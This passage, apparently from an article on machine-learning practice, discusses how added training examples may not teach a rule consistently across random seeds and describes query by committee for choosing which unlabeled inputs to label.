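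Qin and colleagues' experiments with grammar support this, but they also show that a few examples may not be enough to make a model learn the same rule with every seed. Developers should therefore train several runs on the new data and check that all of them pass the stress test on examples that were not added to the training set.

Writing and labeling such examples takes time, and disagreement between models can show which inputs to label first. In a method called query by committee, which *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) traces back to the early 1990s, people run several models on unlabeled inputs and label those on which the models disagree. Each new label is evidence against at least one of the rules the models have learned. The method can't find a mistake that all the models make, so people who know the task still have to write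 some of the examples.
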